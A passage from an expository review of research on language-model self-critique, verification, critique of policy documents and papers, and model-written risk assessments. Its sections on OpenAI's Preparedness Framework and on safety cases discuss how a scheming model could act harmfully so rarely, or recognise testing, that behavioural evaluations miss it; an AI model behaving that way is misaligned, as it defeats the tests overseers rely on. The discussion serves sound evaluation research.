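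Feedback that named the first error gave a clear benefit only in Blocksworld. In the other tasks, most of the benefit came from having many tries and a reliable signal for when to stop, since GPT-4 did about as well in two of them when it started afresh each time with no feedback. In Game of 24, it needed 25 fresh tries to do better than it did with feedback.

### Checking a plan one action at a time

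In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) refuted the general claim that models cannot improve their plans through self-critique. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, solved 49.8 percent of 600 Blocksworld problems with its first plan and 89.3 percent after critiquing and revising its own plans without an outside checker. The same loop reached 91.5 percent with a perfect validator as critic, so self-critique gave nearly all the benefit of a perfect critic.

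The critic's prompt contains the formal rules of the domain and a procedure for checking each action in turn. The model looks up the action's preconditions (what must be true before the action is possible), checks them against the current state, and writes out the resulting state. If it rejects the plan, the plan and the critique stay in the prompt for the next attempt, for up to ten rounds. The 89.3 percent result used a majority vote over five judgments of each plan. A single judgment per plan gave 85.5 percent.

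A three-block problem shows how this works. The hand can pick up a block from the table, or unstack it from another block, if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. It can put the block it is holding on the table, or stack it on a block with nothing on top. At the start, C is on A, and B stands alone. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Suppose the model proposes six steps: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C.

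| Step | Preconditions | Met? | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | Yes | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2. Put C down | Hand holds C | Yes | All three blocks on the table, hand empty |
| 3. Pick up A | A on the table, A clear, hand empty | Yes | Hand holds A |
| 4. Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B clear | Yes | A on B, hand empty, B no longer clear |
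| 5. Pick up B | B on the table, B clear, hand empty | No, A is on B | Plan rejected |

A quick reader could easily approve this plan because it contains both moves the goal seems to require, A onto B and B onto C. Writing down the state after step 4 makes the fault obvious. The next prompt includes the failed plan and the reason it failed, and the remedy is to build the tower from the bottom. After putting C down, the hand picks up B, stacks it on C, then picks up A and stacks it on B. All the preconditions now hold, and the final state matches the goal.

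In a real run that Bohnet and colleagues reproduce, the model needed four attempts to solve a five-block problem. In its first critique, it correctly rejected a plan because the block to be picked up had another block on top of it, but it wrongly stated that the lower block was not on the table. The third plan reached the goal after six of its eight steps and then failed on an unnecessary move. In the fourth plan, which passed, the model replaced this move with a legal but equally unnecessary one, lifting a block and putting it back where it was.

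Most of the improvement came from the instructions. On 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, the full prompt raised accuracy from 55.7 to 79.5 percent. Final accuracy was 74.4 percent without the rules of the domain, and 64.0 percent without both the rules and the numbered procedure. When the prompt only asked the model to evaluate the plan by reasoning it through, accuracy went from 56.1 to 57.5 percent. The model stopped after about 1.7 rounds on average with that prompt, which suggests that it approved most plans almost at once. GPT-4 may have failed in 2023 partly because Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the rules but no procedure for applying them.

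The 89.3 percent result used a prompt with eight sample critiques whose verdicts a validator had confirmed, though versions without sample critiques also gained a lot. Accuracy rose from 60.7 to 93.2 percent on a set of parcel-delivery problems, but only from 18.9 to 32.8 percent on a harder set with more cities and parcels, where even a perfect validator would have raised it to just 38.8 percent. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld at all. On Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini's self-critique did about as well as the validator (37.8 and 37.3 percent), so the model's weakness there was in writing a better plan after a rejection.

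### Checks during the reasoning

These experiments put the critique in a separate step after the answer. Reasoning models do much of their checking in the chain of thought. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that they checked individual steps about 19 times per problem and their overall answer about six times. Corrections during the reasoning tended to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Earlier studies that *ReasoningFlow* cites found that checks of the finished answer mostly restate it, whether or not it is correct.

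Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recover from mistakes planted in their solutions in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted a mistake such as a misplaced decimal point, and the first model continued as if the text were its own. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 still solved 89.3 percent of the grade-school math problems, compared with 96.4 percent without a planted mistake. Command R7B, a small model without reasoning training, fell from 88.0 to 10.8 percent. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model that also lacks such training, solved 43.1 percent with planted mistakes, so reasoning training seems to strengthen an ability that large models already have.

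*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that recovery from planted errors is a poor guide to recovery from natural ones. Phan and colleagues inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. In 55 to 78 percent of grade-school problems, the three DeepSeek models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in the chain of thought but then gave the right final answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 percent. The written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record of what a model has checked. Phan and colleagues also isolated a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanied these unstated corrections, and strengthening it made the models better at finding mistakes.

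Without planted errors, silent recovery was rare. The smallest DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5 percent of the same kind of problems and recovered in the final answer on 1.9 percent, or about one in nine of its wrong conclusions. Planted errors are probably easier to recover from because a false sum in an easy problem conflicts with what the model would have written itself. Natural errors occur where the model's own reasoning goes wrong, and a second look can go wrong in the same way.

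*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured natural errors in ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers identified the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, ran the benchmark's official tests on that solution, and compared the result with that of the agent's own check.

The agents checked their work in 99.5 percent of cases. When a check reported an error, it was right 93 percent of the time, but the checks caught only 61 percent of faulty solutions. They passed about 90 percent of correct ones. Of the solutions that passed, only 52 percent were correct. By the formula for accepted plans, these rates imply that roughly 30 percent of the first solutions were correct, so a pass raised the probability that a solution was correct from about 30 percent to 52 percent. A pass is therefore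 informative, but it is weak grounds for leaving a solution untested.

The agents repaired 49 percent of the errors they detected, ranging from 24 to 76 percent across models. Even so, the work they did after their first complete solution raised accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. Models can also be trained to check their work this way. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model write a first solution and a stronger model take over to check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on the stronger model's part. This raised the share of tasks Qwen3.5-27B solved from 46 to 63 percent, while training on the stronger model's complete solutions raised it only to 55 percent.

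### Models as verifiers of difficult work

Newer models are also much better at judging finished work, although they vary widely. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 1,860 steps from solutions that leading models had written to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians had marked each step. GPT-5 scored 86.5 percent, averaging its accuracy on correct steps and on faulty ones, where guessing would score 50. GPT-4.1 scored 56.2 percent. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps and 86 percent of the faulty ones, nearly the same rates at which GPT-4 had accepted correct and faulty Blocksworld plans two years earlier.

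A verifier can also be useful without writing a critique. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model compares several finished attempts and selects one. This avoids the risk that revision will spoil a good answer, though the model may still select a bad one. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1 percent of a set of command-line tasks with one attempt each. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, chose among five attempts, the success rate was 86.5 percent. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1 percent, so the weaker model achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. This partly supports the premise that a model can check work it could not reliably produce.

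Kwok and colleagues improved the selection of attempts by changing how they read the model's ratings. A model that rates an attempt from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each number, and the usual method keeps only the most likely number. In one comparison between a correct and a faulty solution to a database task, the usual method produced a tie in 88 of 100 runs. With a 20-point scale and an average weighted by the probabilities, the correct solution scored higher in 77 runs and the faulty one in 23. Splitting the question of correctness into three narrower questions also helped, as did repeating the evaluation, though repetition does not remove a consistent bias.

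### What the gains depend on

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared self-critique across tasks with newer models. Accuracy rose most on SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. SAT has explicit rules and a definite right answer, and a model can check its answer one condition at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent and Mistral Large's from 34.6 to 65.0 percent. None of the five models changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 percent of the puzzles.

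The same models also improved on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but these gains are less reassuring. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0 to 13.5 percent, but during revision it abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers and gained a slightly larger number of new ones. A model that changes a multiple-choice answer will sometimes pick the right option by luck, so a small net gain does not show that it recognized its errors. Reports of gains from self-critique should also include the number of right answers lost.

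Stav and colleagues then had two models rate how easily answers could be checked in each part of a varied reasoning benchmark. The average gain rose with this rating (a correlation of 0.65). It was close to zero or negative in parts such as movie recommendation, which required little reasoning and had answers that were hard to check. In the word game Codenames, which has no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored lower as a result. The other four models did slightly better with revision, but Haiku's result shows that a request for critique can lead a model to change its answer almost every time.

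Even a task with exact rules becomes harder to solve and to check when the rules are written in prose. Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same kind of Blocksworld problem in ordinary English and in a formal planning language, using prompts from earlier work. With step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised accuracy from 20.3 to 29.7 percent in English and from 39.2 to 65.0 percent in the formal language.

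Checking each step of an answer finds only errors that show up in some step. If a model misreads the question at the start, the later steps can be consistent and still wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* describes a test for such cases. It treats the written reasoning as a program, changes a detail in the question, and compares the program's result with the model's answer to the changed question. A mismatch suggests that the written reasoning does not match the question. The test exposed many failures that self-checking had missed.

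*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) proposes training models to state their assumptions and intermediate claims, so that a checker that uses little compute can test some of them and the rest stand out as matters of interpretation. In a delivery schedule, for example, a program could check the driving times and the drivers' hours, but not the assumption that customers will accept evening deliveries.

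## Critique of plans and documents with no answer key

Suppose a city asks a model to criticize its plan to open libraries as cooling centers during heat waves. The model objects that nobody is responsible for opening the two libraries that close on Sundays, that the plan has no budget, that it may not reach vulnerable groups, and that the map shows a street under its old name. Only the first objection identifies a serious gap. The budget is in an appendix, the objection about vulnerable groups could be made about almost any public plan, and the old street name is trivial. Three of the four objections are true in some sense, so a precision score of 75 percent would overstate how useful the critique is.

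No plan validator can sort these objections. Someone has to find the appendix, call the libraries and judge how much a Sunday closure matters. One illegal move invalidates a plan in a block puzzle, but a policy can survive many small faults and fail because of one large one. Critiques of research papers and safety arguments are hard to check for the same reasons.

### One framework, judged by o3 and by people

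In 2025, someone asked ChatGPT o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to assess OpenAI's policy on severe risks. The model's numbered list of objections circulated online. Several people also published critiques of the policy, so the model's objections can be compared with theirs.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests for model abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

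Two of the human critiques are blog posts. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project for tracking AI companies' safety practices, published *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what is required, requested or merely allowed under the framework's wording. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI scored 33 percent, just behind Anthropic's 34 percent and well above the median of 18 percent.

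| Raised by | Objection | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and people | "Sufficiently minimize" is undefined | AI Lab Watch agrees |
| o3 and people | Tests show only the least a model can do | AI Lab Watch agrees, and the framework admits it |
| o3 and people | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | Mowshowitz agrees, AI Lab Watch does not |
| o3 and people | Leadership has the final say | Mowshowitz and Coggins and colleagues agree |
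| People only | Only cyber abilities clearly trigger safeguards against a misaligned model | AI Lab Watch |
| People only | Behavioral tests cannot rule out a scheming model | AI Lab Watch |
| People only | A promise of outside audits has gone | AI Lab Watch |
| People only | Autonomy and self-replication get less scrutiny than before | Mowshowitz |
| People only | One sign of Critical self-improvement would come too late | Mowshowitz |
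| o3 only | The "fast-track" lets OpenAI bypass safety review | Wrong |
| o3 only | The test for "net new" risks ignores scale and cost | Wrong |
| o3 only | OpenAI promises only summaries "where feasible" | Wrong |

The shared objections vary in value. The framework already states that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so that objection merely repeats it. AI Lab Watch goes further, arguing that because testing is meant to show that a model is not too capable, OpenAI should add a margin for what better tests might reveal, and that the framework mentions none. The objection to "sufficiently minimize" is stronger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, advertises "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means. The framework describes types of safeguards and ways to test them, but it does not define how much assurance is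 enough.

o3's agreement with a human critic about persuasion is weak evidence because the critic, Mowshowitz, had consulted o3. He quotes its assessment that OpenAI's reasoning was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI was right to drop the persuasion category, so whether o3's point counts as confirmed depends on which expert's view is treated as correct.

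Several of the points that only people raised require knowledge from outside the document. In the earlier version, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit the test results, a promise that AI Lab Watch says it ignored. The new version drops the promise and does not mention this in its list of changes, so a critic who read only the new text could not find the deletion. The earlier version also had a category for "unknown unknowns". Mowshowitz considers its removal a serious loss, while AI Lab Watch says the category never made sense. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

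One sign of the Critical threshold for self-improvement is that OpenAI produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Mowshowitz objects that, by his calculation, at least three generations would have passed before anyone could confirm this. He also reports being told that this sign is only a backstop to an earlier one, which makes the fault less serious.

The framework's text contradicts the three objections in the last group. Under the fast-track, the Safety Advisory Group reviews an urgent risk more quickly. o3's worry had a basis, because another sentence in the framework lets leadership decide without the group. But an official who cited the fast-track as proof would be easy to rebut. The definition of a "net new" risk explicitly covers harm that was not previously possible at the same scale or cost. The phrase about summaries applies only to areas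 still under research. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, although it may redact them.

The human critics are also open to challenge. OpenAI dropped the label "Medium" from the framework because, it said, the label had played no practical role. Coggins and colleagues interpret this as encouraging the release of models with a medium capability for severe harm, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a deleted label. They also disagree with AI Lab Watch about a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Coggins and colleagues see the clause as support for the idea of a race to the bottom, while AI Lab Watch approves of it, partly because OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly. Checking the text, which can expose a misquotation, cannot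 settle a disagreement like this.

This single case shows how to make such a comparison, but not how good models are at criticism. Another prompt or a second run might have produced a different list, and o3 may have read the human critiques if it searched the web. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet Californian and European rules, also partly overlaps with the document.

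### Longer critiques find more and invent more

Measuring how well models criticize requires many documents with known faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) created such a collection for program code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors hid subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered programs without knowing the source of each critique. The team used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

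CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each program. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. But the models reported invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less often than ordinary ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still called the rate "quite high".

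They also found that a critique with more claims was more likely to include any given bug, and more likely to include a false one. To control this balance, they had the model write 28 candidate critiques and picked one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticized. A larger bonus produced longer critiques with more real bugs and more false ones. The team did not know which setting would be best for training. For the heat plan, a long list may be worth having, since checking a false objection takes a phone call, while missing a real problem could leave people without shelter. A ministry that must answer every objection in writing might prefer a short list.

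Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, and their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's. In this arrangement, the person mainly filters out false objections and is unlikely to catch a fault that the model misses.

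The same team ran a less controlled test on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases the critique led them to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating this much in only 6 percent of cases. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged and reading the critiques may have swayed the reviewers.

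### Errors in published papers

Research papers are closer to policy documents because they are long and mix argument with evidence. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors that their authors acknowledged. The errors include faulty proofs, duplicated images and numbers that do not match. o3, the best of the ten models tested on the full set, found 21.1 percent of them. Only 6.1 percent of its objections matched a known error, so a reader would have to check about 16 objections to find one that did.

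*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a very different precision from SPOT's. Researchers examined all 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. SPOT counts an objection as false unless it matches one of the acknowledged errors, which were serious enough to require a correction or retraction, while *To Err Is Human* credits any genuine mistake, however small. The scoring probably does not explain the whole gap, since Son and colleagues examined some of SPOT's unmatched objections with experts and concluded that these were very unlikely to be real errors. Some of the models' mistakes resembled those of students who had misunderstood the material.

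Newer models find more of these errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's tool on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2 percent) in one reading. The tool, which is built around the same model, found 26 (89.7 percent).

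Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21.1 percent. The comparison exaggerates the progress because o3's figure covers every type of error, including duplicated images, and comes from a stricter matching rule. When Son and colleagues gave o3 four attempts at each paper, it found 62.6 percent of equation and proof errors.

Asking a model several times helps because it tends to notice different errors each time. o3 found 37.8 percent of all SPOT errors in four attempts, compared with 18.4 percent in one. Repeated attempts also produce more false objections. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per reading and has a one in ten chance of including the critical one. After ten readings, a person would have to check about 100 issues to find one important one. Their tool instead divides the paper into sections, spends more computing time on the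 difficult ones, searches the web for invented references, and then merges the reports. They did not measure its precision on the 29 errors, so the gain in recall may have come with more false objections.

### What a document leaves out

Many faults in plans are omissions, which are hard to spot because every sentence on the page may be true. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) created omissions and other weaknesses by altering good papers, for example by removing a comparison with an established method or reducing the number of datasets in the experiments. Human experts checked the resulting 1,000 cases. Another 1,000 cases used weaknesses that human reviewers had described in real submissions.

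GPT-4o found only about half of the limitations that people considered very obvious, even though it was told which aspect of the paper to examine, such as its experimental design. An official who asks what is wrong with a plan gives no such hint. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figure is a poor estimate of what current models can do. Letting models look up related papers made their criticism more specific, probably because knowing what similar studies compared makes a missing comparison easier to notice. For the heat plan, the equivalent would be looking up other cities' plans and reports on past heat waves.

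Safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, can have the same kind of gap. If a developer argues that a model will behave well in use because it behaved well in 1,000 test tasks, the argument assumes, without stating it, that the tests would have revealed any dangerous behavior. AI Lab Watch found this gap in the evidence that OpenAI's framework would accept, since a scheming model could act harmfully so rarely that testing would miss it. If a model acted harmfully in one task in 10,000, 1,000 independent tests would miss it about 90 percent of the time. If the model could also tell when it was being tested, even a million tests might not reveal the behavior.

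Results on research papers are weak evidence of how well models find missing premises in safety cases. An expert can usually confirm that a proof lacks a step by working through the mathematics, but whether a safety case needs another premise depends on how AI systems behave in the world. Researchers could delete a stated premise from a safety case and check whether the model notices, using the intact version as a control. This test would cover only premises that someone had already thought of, and the most dangerous gap may be a premise that no one has considered.

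### Objections that fit any plan

A generic objection such as "The plan may not reach vulnerable groups" is hard to refute, so it can score well on precision without helping the city. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found model-written reviews of papers were often generic and seldom entirely accurate. They define a useful limitation as one that affects whether the findings hold, points to something the authors could improve, and rests on accepted practice in the field. The objection about Sundays meets a similar standard for plans because it names the gap and makes the remedy obvious.

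To detect generic criticism, an evaluator can show a reader the objections and two plans, then ask which plan the objections are about. If the reader cannot tell, the critic may not have used the plan's contents. Some human criticism would also fail this test, such as Coggins and colleagues' objection that the Preparedness Framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which applies to nearly every policy published online.

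An objection that applies to many documents can still be important. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They made this common complaint useful by quoting the wording behind each score and suggesting how to improve it. They also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, so much of what they ask for is already in some company's framework. The scores measure only whether a commitment is present, so a company could set a clear threshold far too high and still do well.

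### Serious and trivial faults

A critic that finds every fault can still mislead readers if it hides the important ones among minor ones. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, one critique describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another raises two minor quibbles and makes no errors. The first is arguably more useful, though the second has higher precision. The team therefore asked raters separately about missed serious problems, invented bugs and overall helpfulness.

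*To Err Is Human* gives a rough measure of how well an AI checker can rank faults. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker classed 76 as more substantive and the human reviewers classed 86 that way, with 62 in common. They agreed on 225 of the 263, for a Cohen's kappa of about 0.66, well above chance. But someone who read only the mistakes the checker classed as more substantive would miss 24 of the 86 that the reviewers put in that class. The figures also leave out mistakes the checker never found. In a separate test with 90 planted mistakes, it missed 40 percent.

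Other studies largely avoid the problem of ranking. *FLAWS* plants only errors that invalidate a paper's key claims. Son and colleagues treat a retraction as a sign of a more severe error than a published correction, which is practical but depends on how willing authors are to retract. Policies seldom have even an imperfect marker of severity like this. AI Lab Watch considers the misuse of models for biological attacks and cyberattacks a relatively small danger as long as the developer can withdraw a misused model, and worries more about misaligned models. Someone who expects misuse to do more damage would rank a policy's faults differently, and rereading the policy would not resolve the disagreement.

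### Criticism of sound work

Asking a model to find the faults in a plan implies that the plan has some, and many of the experiments have the same bias. Every paper in SPOT contains an acknowledged error, and most of the code used to train CriticGPT had a planted bug. Such tests can measure how many faults a critic finds, but not how often it would report faults in a sound document. Models in *ScreenProof* raised false alarms about faultless screenshots, which suggests that this is a real problem.

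In a Google trial on real papers, Jayaram and colleagues offered their tool to researchers who were about to submit to two computer science conferences, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. One of the most common complaints was that the tool wrongly called a proof or argument incorrect. At the more mathematical conference, 55.8 percent of the 124 authors who answered the survey said that the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. At the other conference, 64.8 percent of 733 respondents said the same. The trial used an older Gemini model than the test on the 29 errors, and authors who answered the survey may not be typical.

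More than 90 percent of the respondents still found the feedback very or mostly helpful. Authors know their own proofs, so they can often dismiss a false objection quickly, and a real one may save the paper. One author reported that the tool had found a simple bug the team had overlooked for months, and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. An official reviewing another department's plan knows it less well and may spend days on an objection that its author could answer in a minute.

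If a model raises five objections to every plan it sees, only the content of those objections can help a reader judge whether a plan is sound. A city could test whether the objections depend on the plan by giving the model two versions of its heat plan in separate conversations, only one of which names the person who will open the libraries on Sundays. A critic that responds to the plan should point out the missing name only in the version that omits it, while a generic remark about vulnerable groups will probably appear in both critiques.

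## Risk lists and risk estimates written by models

A model asked for a project's risks must write a new analysis rather than critique a finished plan, and this takes several kinds of work. Suppose a river town wants to run a driverless ferry. Assessors first name the hazards, such as the ferry moving off while a passenger is still boarding. They then trace each hazard's possible causes and consequences, and estimate how likely and how harmful it is. They use these estimates to rank the hazards, and propose safeguards for the worst ones, such as a gate that must close before the motor can start.

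A model may handle one of these steps well and another badly. Most studies cover only one or two of them, and there is little evidence on safeguards.

### Naming hazards and tracing causes

Engineers have methods for finding hazards that do not rely on imagination alone. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from one failure and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard may hold or fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. A newer method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), describes the system as a set of controllers that give commands. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is not given, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time, or lasts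 too long or stops too soon. For example, a command to open a ferry's gate is harmless at the dock but dangerous if it comes ten seconds before the ferry docks.

Models can do some of the tasks in such an analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* presents free software that uses models to help engineers complete and manage an STPA. The paper reports high accuracy in tests on analyses that engineers and researchers had built for real systems.

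Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, tested a model on the harder task of writing a whole assessment, for a worksite with self-driving forestry machines, shuttles and drones. Because the project could not share its documents with outside companies, they ran a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on their own computers. The model could search 33 documents, including a finished risk assessment from the railway sector that served as an example. Twelve safety and cybersecurity experts each used the tool for 10 to 15 minutes, and they also evaluated a complete assessment it had generated.

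None of the twelve experts found the assessment trustworthy, although seven thought its threat actors, attack scenarios and descriptions of the main assets were correct and could appear in a real assessment. Eight found inaccuracies. The list of primary assets mixed functions, uses and physical components, but the security standard the project followed allows only core functions in that category. The assessment also tied each threat to a single machine, even though an attack on the drone could also affect the shuttle. The scores for damage and risk level looked arbitrary to the experts and often had no stated reason. Nine experts said basic information was missing, such as a diagram of the system.

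Five experts called parts of the document too generic. It listed "Software Component" as an asset, which nearly every modern machine has, but left out the drone's navigation. The attack tree described unauthorized users in general rather than people with a reason to attack a forestry site. In earlier interviews, the experts had said that the shuttles are exposed while idle in the woods, a danger more specific to the site.

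This result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with better documents. Llama 2 was the newest version of Llama at the time of the study, but the 7B model was small, and much stronger models have come out since. There were no cybersecurity standards specific to forestry for it to search. The study also recorded experts' opinions of the document but did not count the hazards the document missed. Eleven of the twelve experts worked for the same organization. Still, the experts gave specific reasons for their distrust, most of which concern facts about the site that the model did not have or did not use.

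Given a collection of finished professional analyses, one could count how often a model's entries match the professionals'. *SAFARI* (2026) provides such a collection for cars, based on analyses that certified safety engineers made for industrial projects. It covers the hazard, the people at risk, and ratings of how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well a driver could control it. Two engineers reviewed each entry and agreed on about 90 percent of the content before settling their differences. A model's match rate would be hard to interpret if it were much higher than that. Two people would probably agree less if they wrote separate analyses than if they reviewed the same one.

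### Deciding whether a named risk applies

An assessor can give a model a standard list of risks and ask which ones apply, instead of asking it to think of risks itself. *LITMUS* does this for AI systems, using 24 risk categories. It combines a system and a category into a claim, for example that unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice controls, and a model splits that claim into smaller ones. The tool then searches the web for passages on each smaller claim and calculates whether they support it. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, the tool counts the risk as relevant.

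The researchers tested the tool on 200 real incidents, rewritten as neutral descriptions of planned systems so the text did not reveal what had gone wrong. They added 120 pairs, written by ChatGPT, in which the risk should not apply. They gave each case to the tool and to an ordinary model, GPT-OSS-120B, once with the claim that the risk applied and once with the claim that it did not.

| | Real risks found (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
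|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 199 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 200 | 55 |
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 196 | 33 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 177 | 11 |

GPT-OSS-120B missed almost no risks, but it also flagged a risk in 27 to 46 percent of the cases that should have had none. LITMUS raised far fewer false alarms when the claim was negative but missed more risks. It flagged a risk in 229 of the 320 cases with one wording and in 188 with the other, so at least 41 verdicts changed. This suggests that the wording matters, although the researchers take LITMUS's combined score of 0.91 with both wordings as a sign that it does not.

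The tool's search for evidence can also mislead it. In one incident, the property company Zillow closed its home-buying division after inaccurate price predictions. Given a neutral description of a system for forecasting house prices, LITMUS found papers about highly accurate forecasting models and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk. But a particular company's model may be less accurate than the ones in those papers. LITMUS also treats missing evidence as a reason to reject a risk, which makes it more likely to miss new dangers. For example, it often rated harms from interactions between several AI systems as unsupported because there is little literature on them.

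Three experts then checked 50 of the tool's records. LITMUS matched their majority view in 129 of 146 judgments, or 88.4 percent. The match was 98 percent on whether a risk scenario fitted the system's stated use, 81 percent on whether the evidence was relevant, and 86 percent on whether the tool had correctly labeled the evidence as supporting or contradicting the claim. These figures leave out four judgments on which the experts had no majority. The experts could also see the tool's own label, which may have swayed them. On average, pairs of experts agreed with each other 72 percent of the time.

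### Rating and ranking

Deciding which risks to fix first requires rating each one, not just a yes or no. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, 50 professionals and five models rated risks on a scale from 0 to 10. Each took the role of an analyst checking a supplier and read its answers to 18 questions based on the CIS Controls, a widely used set of security practices. The supplier was fictional, and its answers were mostly reassuring, as real suppliers' answers tend to be. Each model rated everything five times.

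The professionals' average rating was 3.60, and the models' was 1.94. Senior staff and specialists averaged 3.87, and the other professionals averaged 3.12. ChatGPT 5 came closest to the professionals, with an average of 2.92. The paper concludes that the models rated risks lower than every group did, but the gap between ChatGPT 5 and the less senior group was small enough to be due to chance.

Because the company is fictional, nobody knows the right ratings, and the models' low ratings may not be the underestimates that the paper describes. The professionals also disagreed widely. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.44, larger than the gap of 1.66 between their average and the models'. When the supplier said that its inventory covered about 98 percent of its hardware, the professionals gave an average of 3.7 and the models gave between 0.6 and 1.8. The professionals may have worried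 about the missing 2 percent or learned to discount what suppliers say about themselves. Either habit could be wise, but only a record of later breaches at real suppliers could show whether it was.

The models did better at ranking. The five answers that the professionals found most worrying, on average, were also the five that ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated highest. Over all 18 answers, the models' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the professionals'. This helps someone decide where to look first, but a good ranking can still lead to very different decisions. If the company followed up on every answer rated 3 or more, it would follow up on 17 of the 18 using the professionals' averages but only three using Gemini's, even though Gemini's ratings had the highest correlation with the professionals' of any model.

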